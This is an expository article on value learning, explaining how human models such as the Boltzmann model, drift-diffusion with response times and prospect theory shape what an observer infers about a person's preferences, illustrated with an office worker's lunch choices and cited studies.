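# Cognitive models of human decision-making in value learning

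## Why inferring what people want requires a model of how they choose

Value learning is the task of inferring what a person wants from their actions, choices or feedback. Engineers need it for machines that assist people, since much of what people want is hard to write down as instructions. Economists and psychologists do the same when they infer preferences from purchases or experimental choices. In each case only the behaviour is visible, so inferring what people want requires an assumption about how their wants produce their behaviour. This assumption is called the human model, and it specifies how likely a person is to take each action, given what they want. The cognitive models that psychologists and economists have built from experiments are candidates for the human model.

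Suppose an office worker says she wants to save money but buys lunch at a café on most working days, although food from home would cost a third as much. She may value the lunch more than the money, despite what she says. She may value the savings more but give in at noon, when she is hungry and the café is close. Or she may have no idea how much the lunches cost her over a year. Her purchases fit all three explanations, but the right help depends on which one is true. An assistant that accepted the first would reserve her a table, while one that accepted the second would remind her the evening before to pack something.

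### Reward, policy and human model

The usual notation for such problems is the Markov decision process, which describes someone acting repeatedly when each action affects what comes next. It consists of states (the hour, her bank balance, whether there is food in her bag), actions (buy lunch, eat what she brought), transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. The reward function R gives a number for how much the person values each outcome or state, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The person's policy is the probability of each action in each state. An observer can see the policy, or at least samples from it, and wants to infer the reward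 function.

A perfectly rational person takes whichever action leads to the largest expected total of discounted reward. The best achievable total from a state, V(s), obeys the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The value of a state is thus the reward of the best next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads, averaged over the possible results. People can depart from every part of this equation. They may fail to pick the best step, hold wrong beliefs about P, weigh gains and losses unequally, discount in a way that γ does not capture, or look only a few steps ahead. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates such departures by altering the equation one part at a time. It defines the human model as a function d, called a planner, that takes the reward parameters θ and returns a policy, π = d(θ). A planner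 counts as irrational if, for at least one possible θ, its policy earns less reward than the best policy would.

### Bayes' rule for value learning

Inference runs the planner in reverse. By Bayes' rule,

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The term on the right is a prior, the probability that an observer gives each reward function before seeing any behaviour. The term on the left is the probability the observer should give it afterwards. The middle term is the human model, the probability that the person would behave this way if they had that reward function. The calculation requires this term, so the observer is using a human model even if they never state one.

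Suppose the office worker has one of two reward functions: she prefers buying lunch, or she prefers saving. Because she says she wants to save, the observer starts with a probability of 0.8 that she prefers saving. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that each day is independent. In the near-rational model, she does what she prefers on 95% of days. In the temptation model, if she prefers saving, she still buys lunch on 80% of days.

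| | Near-rational model | Temptation model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying, if she prefers the lunch | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance of buying, if she prefers saving | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Probability that she prefers the lunch, at the start | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The same, after one bought lunch | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| The same, after eight bought lunches in ten days | almost 1 | 0.06 |

One purchase is enough to reverse the conclusion under the first model but barely changes it under the second. After ten days the disagreement is worse, because the two observers have seen identical behaviour and are nearly sure of opposite conclusions. The eight-in-ten pattern does not settle which model is right either, since a person who prefers the lunch and acts against her preference on a fifth of days would produce exactly the same record.

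### Where the idea came from

In computer science, value learning from observed sequences of actions is called inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what natural systems are optimising. Their definition asks for a reward function given "observed, optimal behavior". Even under this assumption, they found that many reward functions fit the same policy (a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal), so they used a heuristic that chooses the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship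 Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* kept the optimality assumption, treating an expert, such as a skilled driver, as someone trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the usual reason for inferring a reward function instead of copying the policy, which is that a reward function is compact and carries over to other agents and somewhat different circumstances. When the café closes for the day, knowing what the office worker wanted from it is still useful, while a copy of her habits is not.

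Rationality was a natural first assumption about how people choose. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, point out that anyone who knows a rational agent's utilities can derive its actions in a setting nobody has studied, and that engineers already used the mathematics to design controllers. But they note that the assumption is false. From the 1970s, psychologists led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented how people's decisions violate it. A value learner needs a model that is both accurate and general. The long list of biases that followed made predictions more accurate in particular situations but less general, since it is hard to know which bias will dominate in a new situation.

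In *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* (2026), Lawrence Chan recalls a hope from the early to mid-2010s that inverse reinforcement learning could extract human values from a large record of behaviour, and that an AI system could then maximise them. The assumption that people are perfectly rational proved untenable, and the standard replacement became the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its value. This model allows for random errors but not for systematic ones like the office worker's, which goes the same way nearly every noon. Behaviour alone does not in general reveal both the reward and how people choose, so to do better, a method must either assume a richer human model or learn one from data, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) puts it.

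### Two things called a prior

An observer who is unsure which human model is right can assign probabilities to several models and to the parameters of each. These probabilities form a prior in the statistical sense, a distribution over hypotheses. The observer can then use Bayes' rule to update beliefs about the reward and the model together. Suppose the observer of the office worker starts by giving the near-rational and temptation models equal chances. After seeing her buy one lunch, the observer puts the probability that she prefers the lunch at 0.36. The probability of the temptation model also rises from 0.50 to 0.78, because a purchase is surprising under the near-rational model if she meant what she said.

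Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, wanted a neural network that predicts choices between gambles, but had too little human data to train one from scratch. They ran an existing psychological model on about 100,000 made-up gamble problems, trained the network to imitate its answers, and then adjusted the network slightly on real human choices. On data from a 2015 prediction competition, this reduced the squared error to 0.0053, from 0.0070 for the best earlier result. The team then collected 242,879 human judgements on 13,006 problems to see when pre-training helps. With 1% of the training data, the pre-trained network had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.039 for one that started from random weights. With all the training data, the errors were nearly the same, at 0.00945 and 0.00947.

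So the cognitive model here is a starting point for a flexible predictor, and its influence fades as human data accumulate. The influence of a prior over human models can persist, because when two combinations of want and weakness predict the same behaviour, as with the eight lunches in ten, observing more of that behaviour never changes the relative odds the prior gave them. The network also outputs only the probability of a choice, so it can predict very well without containing a separate quantity for what the person wants. Below, "prior" on its own has the statistical meaning.

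### What counts as support for a human model

Calling a model "empirically validated" can mean five things: the effect behind it replicates, it predicts choices that weren't used to fit it, simulating it reproduces known effects, it transfers to new tasks, or fitting it to data recovers its parameters.

Most people turn down an even chance of winning or losing $100 and take a certain $0 instead. Replication across many laboratories shows that this effect is real, but several models may explain it, and replication does not show how strong the tendency is in any one person.

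Held-out prediction tests a model on choices that were not used to fit it, which guards against a model that has only memorised its data. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, give the extreme case of a model with one parameter per choice, which fits perfectly and predicts nothing. Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026) used this test in a study close to value learning, *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*. They had 72 volunteers rate and choose among rewards, punishments and efforts, such as a chocolate cookie or five flights of stairs. Their model gives each item a hidden value and derives both ratings and choices from it. When they left some choices out of the fitting, the hidden values predicted those choices better than the volunteers' own ratings did in every comparison, though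 only weakly for choices between two efforts (p = 0.09).

A model can predict choices well and still have the wrong mechanism, which simulating the model can reveal. Wilson and Collins describe an example from Palminteri and colleagues, in which an artificial learner chooses between two options and the better one later becomes the worse one. A model that only repeats earlier choices fits the learner's record better than one that responds to wins and losses, because the learner often repeats its choices. But when the repeating model is simulated, it never switches after the reversal, because its behavior doesn't depend on reward. As a model of humans, it would be useless for value learning however well it fit the data, because choices that aren't affected by what people want carry no information about what they want.

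A café deciding how many sandwiches to make only needs a forecast, so it does not need to know whether the office worker is greedy or weak-willed. Value learning aims to estimate the reward function, which is itself one of the unknown parameters, so parameter recovery matters far more. Wilson and Collins describe testing recovery by simulating choices from known parameter values, fitting the model to those choices, and comparing the fitted values with the true ones. Jaffré and colleagues did this with 1,000 simulated participants. The model recovered average hidden values for rewards, punishments and efforts well, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.91 between true and recovered figures. It recovered the spread of values across items much less well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.46. For the parameter that sets how sharply people choose between two items of the same kind, a close relative of the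 rationality parameter in the Boltzmann model, the correlation was 0.04, which means it was not recovered at all. Yet the same model matched the real volunteers' choices of that kind with a balanced accuracy of 0.96. This is partly because doubling every hidden value and halving every such parameter leaves all predictions unchanged.

Recovery is also a best case, because the fitted model is the one that generated the data. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because checking rewards inferred from real people requires knowing their true rewards, which an experimenter can learn only through behaviour or reports that the same biases may distort. Psychologists usually avoid this problem by designing experiments in which they can assume what participants want, for instance to earn as much money as possible. A human model fitted in those experiments must then work on people whose wants nobody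 knows, so value learning depends on transfer from the start.

The evidence on whether parameters transfer between tasks is discouraging, at least for models of learning from reward. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. The learning rate for good outcomes, which measures how far one success shifts a person's estimate, averaged 0.07 in one task, 0.22 in another and 0.77 in the third. Parameter values varied more between tasks than between people. Some of this variation is sensible adjustment, since the highest rate came from the task in which the winning option switched without warning. People's relative standing on this learning rate and on the amount of random error was more consistent, but only between the more similar tasks. To rule out faulty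 fitting as the explanation, the team simulated people whose parameters stayed the same across tasks. Most of the correlations between tasks were lower in the real participants than in the simulated ones.

Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, found the same split in 548 adults across five tasks. Most parameters passed the recovery test easily and were fairly stable when 115 of the participants returned two weeks later. But parameters that supposedly measure the same trait in different tasks were mostly unrelated. The strongest correlation, between two versions of the rationality parameter, was 0.23, or about 0.35 after allowing for measurement noise. At 0.35, one version accounts for about an eighth of the variation in the other. How consistently someone chooses among doors on a screen is therefore a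 weak guide to how consistently she chooses between slot machines, and there is little reason to expect it to be a better guide to everyday choices such as what to have for lunch.

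## Random error in choice, and what response times add

Most value-learning methods reduce a person's consistency to a single number, the rationality parameter β of the Boltzmann model. If R(i) is the reward that option i brings, the model gives the probability of choosing it as

P(i) = exp(βR(i)) / Σ exp(βR(j))

where the sum runs over every option on offer. With two options, only the difference between them matters: P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)])). At β = 1, a person picks an option that is better by 1 on 73% of occasions, and one that is better by 2 on 88%. Expensive mistakes are therefore rarer than cheap ones. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes ever closer to always taking the best option.

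When one choice leads to another, the long-run value of an action replaces R in the formula. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two versions of this value, one that assumes the person will take the best action at every later step and one that allows for later errors. Roboticists often apply the formula once to a whole path, so the probability of a path grows exponentially with its total reward.

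### Two derivations of the formula

The formula follows from two accounts of choice, and β measures something different in each. The older account is about error. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce assumed that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. This implies that each option has a positive weight and that people choose it with probability proportional to that weight. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains that making the weight an exponential function of reward turns Luce's rule into the Boltzmann model.

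The economist Daniel McFadden reached the same formula in the 1970s from random utility. On each occasion the person values option i at U(i) = R(i) + ε(i), where ε(i) is a random error, and she picks whichever option has the highest U. Suppose the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random draws. The chance that an error falls below x is then exp(−exp(−βx)), and the errors have a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. To find P(i), take any level u, multiply the probability density of U(i) at u by the chance that every other valuation lies below u, and add up over all u. With S standing for Σ exp(βR(j)), this gives

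P(i) = ∫ β exp(βR(i)) exp(−βu) exp(−S exp(−βu)) du

Substituting z = exp(−βu) leaves exp(βR(i)) times the integral of exp(−Sz) from zero to infinity, which is exp(βR(i))/S, the Boltzmann formula.

Here β is the inverse of the size of the errors, but the derivation does not determine their source. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) lists three possibilities: noise in how a person perceives the options, passing changes in her tastes, and differences among people whose choices an analyst has pooled. Only the first is clearly a mistake. If the office worker's tastes change from day to day, her choice of the salad bar on Tuesday may count as an "error" in the model, but it reflects what she wants that day.

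The second derivation treats imprecision as thrift. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun published it in 2013, borrowing from thermodynamics. As Cundy and Filan describe it, the agent starts out indifferent between actions and can spend a limited amount of energy on finding out which ones pay well. Formally, she chooses her probabilities P(i) to maximise

Σ P(i)R(i) − (1/β) Σ P(i) log[P(i)/P₀(i)]

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from her starting probabilities, P₀(i). Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the probabilities adding up to one, gives P(i) ∝ P₀(i) exp(βR(i)), which is the Boltzmann model if all the starting probabilities are equal. Suppose two options are worth 1 and 0, their starting probabilities are equal, and β = 1. Choosing at random gives an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty. Always choosing the better option gives a reward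 of 1 and a penalty of 0.69. Choosing it 73% of the time gives an expected reward of 0.73 and a penalty of 0.11, which leaves 0.62, the best she can do. Under this interpretation, a low β means that thinking takes a lot of effort, not that the person is careless.

Economists have derived the same formula from models of rational inattention, in which people decide how much to find out before they choose. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that it holds if finding out lowers a person's utility in proportion to the amount of Shannon information she gains. P₀(i) is then how often she picks i across all the situations she expects to face. Because P₀(i) exp(βR(i)) equals exp(βR(i) + log P₀(i)), an observer who leaves out these starting probabilities will mistake habit for preference. If the office worker starts out three times as likely to head for the café as to stay at her desk,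 the plain Boltzmann model overestimates βR for the café relative to the desk by log 3, or about 1.1.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions a further, purely statistical justification for the Boltzmann distribution. Among all distributions that match certain features of the observed behaviour, it has the most entropy, so it adds the fewest assumptions. That is a good reason for an engineer to use it, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

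### β and the scale of the reward

In every version of the formula, β and R appear only as a product, so choices can reveal βR (up to an added constant) but never R by itself, however many choices we observe. If the office worker takes the soup over the salad 73% of the time, she may care a lot and choose sloppily (a difference in R of 10 and a β of 0.1), or hardly care and choose precisely (a difference of 0.1 and a β of 10). The same ambiguity is partly why Jaffré and colleagues could not recover their choice parameters.

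An assistant that only orders her lunch can ignore the scale of her rewards, because multiplying them all by ten does not change which lunch is best for her. The scale matters when the assistant has to weigh her wishes against a colleague's, because it must then compare how much each of them cares. It also matters when β changes between situations. If she chooses carefully on Fridays and in a rush on Mondays, an observer who assumes one fixed β will conclude that she likes soup less on Mondays. Some methods of training language models on human feedback let β vary from one comparison to the next.

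### Similar options and other effects of context

Luce's assumption about odds has a famous counterexample. A commuter likes her car and the red bus equally, so the Boltzmann model gives each a share of 1/2. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, and the model now gives each of the three options 1/3. But a commuter who doesn't care about the colour of buses would still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses. An observer who used the Boltzmann model to infer her preferences from these shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 would conclude that βR is higher for the car than for either bus by log 2, or about 0.69, even though she likes all three equally.

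The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann model exactly obeys the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle behind Luce's assumption, in Luce's sense of the term. People violate the principle in that sense, though Cundy and Filan write that the model does.

People also break this rule when no options are duplicates. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered participants either $6 or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When a second, plainer pen was also available, only 2% chose it, and the share choosing the elegant pen rose to 46%. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular when a clearly worse version of it is also available. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when a new option makes it the middle one. Participants in the same research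 split evenly between cameras priced at about $170 and $240. When a $470 camera was added, 57% took the middle one and 22% the cheapest, although the Boltzmann model requires those two to keep equal shares.

The pen result is harder to account for than the bus example. In any model where people give each option a random valuation and choose the highest, adding an option can only take choices away from the others, so no error distribution can make the elegant pen more popular. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because the attraction effect is fragile. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that it appeared when numbers described the products but mostly vanished when participants could see or taste them.

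For anyone inferring rewards from movement, duplicates are the more pressing problem, because an arm reaching for a cup has endless nearly identical paths to choose from. Bobu and colleagues propose a repair called LESS, which divides the weight of each path by how much company it has:

P(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / Σ s(path, other path)

The similarity s is largest for paths with the same features, such as length or distance from an obstacle, and decreases as their features differ more. The sum includes the path itself. In the commuter example, the rule halves the weight of each bus, so the car keeps its share of 1/2.

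To test the rule, Bobu and colleagues asked 77 people online to pick a route around an obstacle on a grid. One group saw one good route on each side, and 47.5% went left. The other group saw the same left-hand route and three similar, equally short ones on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that the left-hand share would fall to 23%, and LESS predicted that it would stay at 47.5%. It was 41%. The second group had only 37 people, but that was enough to reject the Boltzmann prediction, though not the LESS prediction. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand routes over its neighbours, which neither model predicted.

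The flaw distorts inference as well as prediction. Under the Boltzmann model, a demonstration that lies among many similar paths counts as weak evidence of what the person wants, because the person had many other good options, while an isolated path counts as strong evidence. In simulations, each model recovered the true reward better when the simulated people followed that same model, so the benefit of LESS depends on people behaving as it assumes. Bobu and colleagues then had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. These people's true rewards were unknown, so the team measured only how stable the inferred rewards were when the computer compared each demonstration with different samples of alternative paths. In the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS was more stable for single demonstrations when the samples were small. When the team pooled all twelve people's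 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more stable.

### Whether the noise is random

A choice looks random whenever a model omits its cause, so β may reflect what the model leaves out as much as how inconsistently the person chooses. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) examined this using pooled data from 1,392 people who made about 1.27 million plays on pairs of slot machines. Each game began with four forced plays, which gave some information about both machines, followed by either one free choice or six. With six choices, trying the machine that looks worse can be worthwhile because the player can use what they learn in later choices.

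The standard model for this task is the Boltzmann model plus a bonus for the less familiar machine and a term for favouring the left or the right. When it is fitted to the first free choice of each game, β is lower, meaning choices are noisier, in the long games than in the short ones. Luo and colleagues trained seven kinds of neural network to see whether a more flexible model could find a pattern in the extra noise. The networks fitted better, scoring between 0.312 and 0.385 against 0.217 for the standard model, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing from the overall frequencies and 1 is perfect. Some of the variation that the standard model treats as noise therefore has a pattern.

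First choices were still harder to predict in long games than in short ones. With the participant's identity as an input, the networks predicted 81.9% of first choices in short games and 75.9% in long ones. The standard model, fitted to each person separately, predicted 79.9% and 73.7%. The networks were therefore about two percentage points more accurate for both game lengths, and the gap between short and long games stayed at about six points. This gap was already present in participants' first game, and adding information from earlier games did not close it. Within the long games, choices became easier to predict as fewer opportunities to use new knowledge remained.

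The paper's title overstates this evidence. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the gap alone does not show that choices are truly random, because they did not measure gaze, fidgeting or boredom, any of which might determine a choice that looks random. For value learning, the more useful finding is that people become less predictable when variety is valuable to them. If someone tries five cafés in her first week at a new job to find out which one she likes, an observer who assumes a fixed β would conclude that she hardly prefers one to another.

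### Choice as a race between two boundaries

The Boltzmann model gives the result of a decision and leaves out the deciding. The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, covers both. A person comparing two options starts with her evidence at zero. Every moment adds a little more evidence, part signal and part noise, so that after time τ the total is

E(τ) = vτ + B(τ)

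The drift v is the average speed at which the evidence moves towards the better option, and in choices about value it stands for the difference in reward. B(τ) is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose variance equals the time elapsed. When the total reaches +a she takes the better option, and when it reaches −a she takes the other. The boundary a represents caution, because she needs more evidence to reach a wider boundary. Her measured response time also includes some non-decision time, spent reading the options and pressing a button.

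Two short arguments yield the main predictions. For a process of this kind, the average of exp(−2vE) stays at its starting value of 1. If P is the chance of finishing at +a, then P exp(−2av) + (1 − P) exp(2av) = 1, and solving for P gives

P(better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

The evidence also grows at an average speed of v, so the average finishing level, a(2P − 1), must equal v times the mean decision time. Since 2P − 1 works out as the hyperbolic tangent of av,

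mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

The first formula is the Boltzmann model with β = 2a. In this account the rationality parameter is caution, and a person can raise it at will by taking longer. The second formula makes it possible to separate caution from the strength of a preference, as two imaginary people show:

| | Mild preference, cautious | Strong preference, hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Drift v | 0.5 | 1 |
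| Boundary a | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of choosing the better option | 73% | 73% |
| Mean decision time | 0.92 | 0.23 |

Their choices are indistinguishable, because choices depend only on the product av, which is 0.5 for both. But the cautious person takes four times as long. If a choice of the better option counts as +1 and a choice of the other as −1, the average choice divided by the mean decision time equals v/a, which is 0.5 for the cautious person and 2 for the other. Multiplying v/a by av gives v², so an observer who has both choices and response times can work out v and a separately.

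The formulas set the size of the noise to one, and doubling drift, boundary and noise together would change neither the choices nor the response times. Response times therefore reveal the strength of a person's preference only relative to that person's noise. Comparing the office worker's drift with her colleague's still requires assuming that their noise is equal and that a unit of reward moves the evidence equally fast in both.

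### How well the model fits

The model predicts that people choose more consistently and faster when one option is much better. Both patterns are among the best established in psychology. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues trace them back to experiments on perception, in which there is a right answer. In 1967, for example, Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer found the effect on speed even when people only had to say which of two numbers was larger. An experiment from 1937 found both patterns in choices between colours, where the only standard is a person's own liking. Later experiments found the effect on speed in choices between gambles and in choices between money now and money later.

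People therefore spend the most time on the decisions that matter least, those between options of similar value. This makes sense if they don't know at the outset how close the options are, because discovering that two sandwiches are equally good takes longer than recognising that one is awful.

In the simplest version of the model, v and a are fixed, which makes the choice and the response time statistically independent, so wrong choices should take as long as right ones. In experiments, however, errors are often slower. Modellers account for this by letting the drift vary from trial to trial, or by letting the boundaries close in over time, so that a person who is still undecided settles for less evidence. Both changes improve the fit, but they make it harder to infer v from the time of a single decision.

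Attention complicates the inference further. In 2010 Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel tracked the eyes of 39 hungry students choosing between snacks. In their version of the model, the evidence moves towards snack A at a speed proportional to R(A) − θR(B) while the student looks at A, and to θR(A) − R(B) while the student looks at B. The best-fitting θ was about 0.3, so a snack counted for roughly a third of its value while the student was looking at the other one. If two snacks are both worth 2 and someone looks at A 60% of the time, the speed is 1.4 towards A during that time and 1.4 towards B during the rest, which averages 0.28 towards A. A shop could increase sales of A by putting it at eye level, and an observer without eye-tracking data would think customers had come to like it more.

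### Recovering preferences from response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked what response times can reveal without a detailed model such as drift-diffusion. In random utility models, choices reveal nothing about preferences without an assumption about the errors. Suppose the office worker picks soup on 60% of days, because on those days soup seems better by 1. On the other 40%, salad seems better by 2. She usually picks soup, but on average she values salad more, by 0.2. Most analysts rule this out by assuming that errors are symmetric, which cannot be tested with choice data alone.

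Response times can exclude it if one thing is true, namely that a larger difference in value on a given day produces a faster decision. In the example, she would then choose salad quickly and soup slowly. If her salad choices are in fact the slow ones, large differences in favour of salad cannot be hiding in the data. The exact condition uses p, the probability of choosing x, and F, the share of choices of each option that the person has made by time t. She prefers x to y (or at least likes it as much) if

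(1 − p)F_y(t) ≤ pF_x(t) for every t

In other words, within any given response time, she must have chosen x at least as often as y. The condition does not depend on the shape of the errors or on exactly how speed relates to value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that it recovers every preference correctly if the data come from a random utility model with symmetric errors or from a drift-diffusion model, including one whose boundaries narrow over time.

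Under the stronger assumption that errors are symmetric, response times reveal preferences between options that the person has never compared. If she takes z over x slowly and z over y quickly, then x must be closer to z in value, so she prefers x to y. Because both choices and times vary, the proof measures speed by a percentile that depends on how often she chose z, rather than by the mean or median. If she took z over x with probability p, the measure is the time by which she had made a fraction (1 − p)/p of her choices of z over x. If the errors also have the same distribution for every pair, the times give the exact probability that she will choose x over y. The abstract of the version published in 2021 reports "remarkable prediction accuracy" when the tools are applied.

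All of this requires whole distributions of response times, which means repeating the same choice many times, as a laboratory can. Most machine learning datasets contain each comparison only once or a few times, so algorithms that use response times have to share information between comparisons.

### Algorithms that learn from choices and times

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this by assuming that an option's value is a weighted sum of known features. For each pair of options, it divides the average choice by the average decision time, which equals v/a under drift-diffusion, and then finds the weights by ordinary linear regression. The paper gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. Their choices carry almost no information about how much they dislike each product, but they skip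 products they detest faster than ones they mildly dislike.

That example also shows that response times help most when preferences are strong, because choices that vary little reveal less by themselves than the varied choices produced by weak preferences. Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three existing datasets, then simulated that person's answers while an algorithm searched for their favourite option within a limited time. Using response times reduced the algorithm's error rate in all three datasets, and ignoring non-decision time made hardly any difference. But the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so these results show how much response times help if the model is true.

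The same reservation applies to much of the work that followed. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that, for linear rewards, the error of a choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards, while the error of their estimate grows only polynomially. They designed their method so that small errors in predicting response times barely affect the inferred reward, which lets them use it to train neural networks. Their largest test used a real collection of computer-generated images, but a scoring model and a simulated drift-diffusion process generated the preferences and response times. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, extend the approach to other models of decision-making and show that, under drift-diffusion, the estimates converge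 at a rate of 1/n for n observations.

Response times also help when choices from different people are pooled. Suppose three people with the same boundary of 1 compare two answers from a chatbot. One strongly prefers the first answer, with a drift of 3, and the other two mildly prefer the second, with drifts of −1. The average drift is positive, so the first answer is better liked on average. Yet only 41% of their pooled choices would favor it, so a model fitted to those choices would rank it second. Response times provide the missing information about how strong each preference is, because the first person decides in less than half the time the others need.

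Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, turn this into a method that works even if every person is anonymous and answers only once. It estimates the common boundary from the fastest responses and converts each choice and its time into an unbiased estimate of that person's drift. They tested it on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They compared the pooled estimates with the average of the preferences estimated for each person separately, using a measure where 1 means that the two point in exactly the same direction. Estimates from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, while those that also used response times reached 0.998. The gain is small because choices alone had nearly reached the target. The method also assumes that everyone is equally cautious, which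 is doubtful, and people who hurry through the questions will appear to have stronger preferences than they do.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that a person's faster answers tend to reflect stronger preferences than their slower ones. It ranks each person's comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to give larger differences in value to the faster ones. With simulated response times, it matched a choice-only model while using 61% to 83% of the data.

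Kaufmann and colleagues also tested it on the recorded response times of 227 crowdworkers who had compared texts written by language models, but the times did not help. Agreement was a better guide to the strength of a preference. Four people had judged each pair, and treating unanimous pairs as stronger preferences than divided ones raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. Using the workers' own reports of whether their preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could be chance. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the task made the timing data less useful, because the recorded times included rating several qualities of each text and justifying the answers.

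## Prospect theory: how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities

In the Boltzmann model, people make mistakes, but when there are two options they still take the better one more than half the time. Many risky choices break this rule. Offered $100 for certain or an 80% chance of $130, most people take the $100, although the gamble pays $104 on average. If reward is money, the model cannot predict that majority at any value of β. The observer needs a different account of what a gamble is worth to a person, and economists have two main ones, expected utility and prospect theory.

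### Expected utility and a refused bet

Expected utility goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising it. For a person with wealth W, a gamble that pays xᵢ with probability pᵢ is worth

Σ pᵢ u(W + xᵢ)

where u is the utility of the wealth she ends up with. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, u is concave, and she turns down fair bets.

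Suppose the office worker refuses an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, which is worth $5 on average. If she owns $50,000 and u is the logarithm, a common choice, the bet is as good to her as a gift of $4.89, and she should take it. With logarithmic utility, she would refuse only if she owned less than $1,100. An observer who assumes she maximizes expected utility must therefore conclude that her utility function curves much more sharply than a logarithm.

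In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin worked out where that conclusion leads. Assume that she would refuse the bet at any level of wealth. Her refusal means that winning $110 would add no more utility than losing $100 would remove. Write u′ for the utility of one further dollar. Because u is concave, each of the 110 dollars adds at least u′(W + 110), and each of the 100 dollars costs her at most u′(W − 100), so

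110 u′(W + 110) ≤ 100 u′(W − 100)

Each additional $210 of wealth therefore reduces the value of a further dollar to at most 10/11 of what it was. Adding up these $210 blocks shows that an infinite fortune is worth at most 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …), or 2,310 times what one dollar is worth to her today. Each $210 she loses makes a dollar at least 10% more valuable, so losing eight blocks, or $1,680, reduces her utility by at least 210 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁷), about 2,400 times the value of today's dollar. She must therefore refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $1,680, no matter how large the prize is. Rabin's tighter calculation lowers this loss to $1,000.

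Hardly anyone would turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning a billion. The argument assumes that she would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, but an observer sees her at only one. If the assumption is roughly right, an assistant that learned her utility from small bets would be far too cautious when managing her pension. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to general alternatives to expected utility, so giving up expected utility does not by itself solve the problem.

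### Value measured from a reference point

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, avoids the trap by valuing changes instead of final wealth. The current version, cumulative prospect theory, comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. A person compares each outcome with a reference point, often what she has now, and counts anything above it as a gain and anything below it as a loss. Her value function is

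v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

An exponent α below 1 means the difference between $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between $110 and $120. The coefficient λ measures loss aversion, the extra weight people give to a loss compared with a gain of the same size. The median estimates were 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ.

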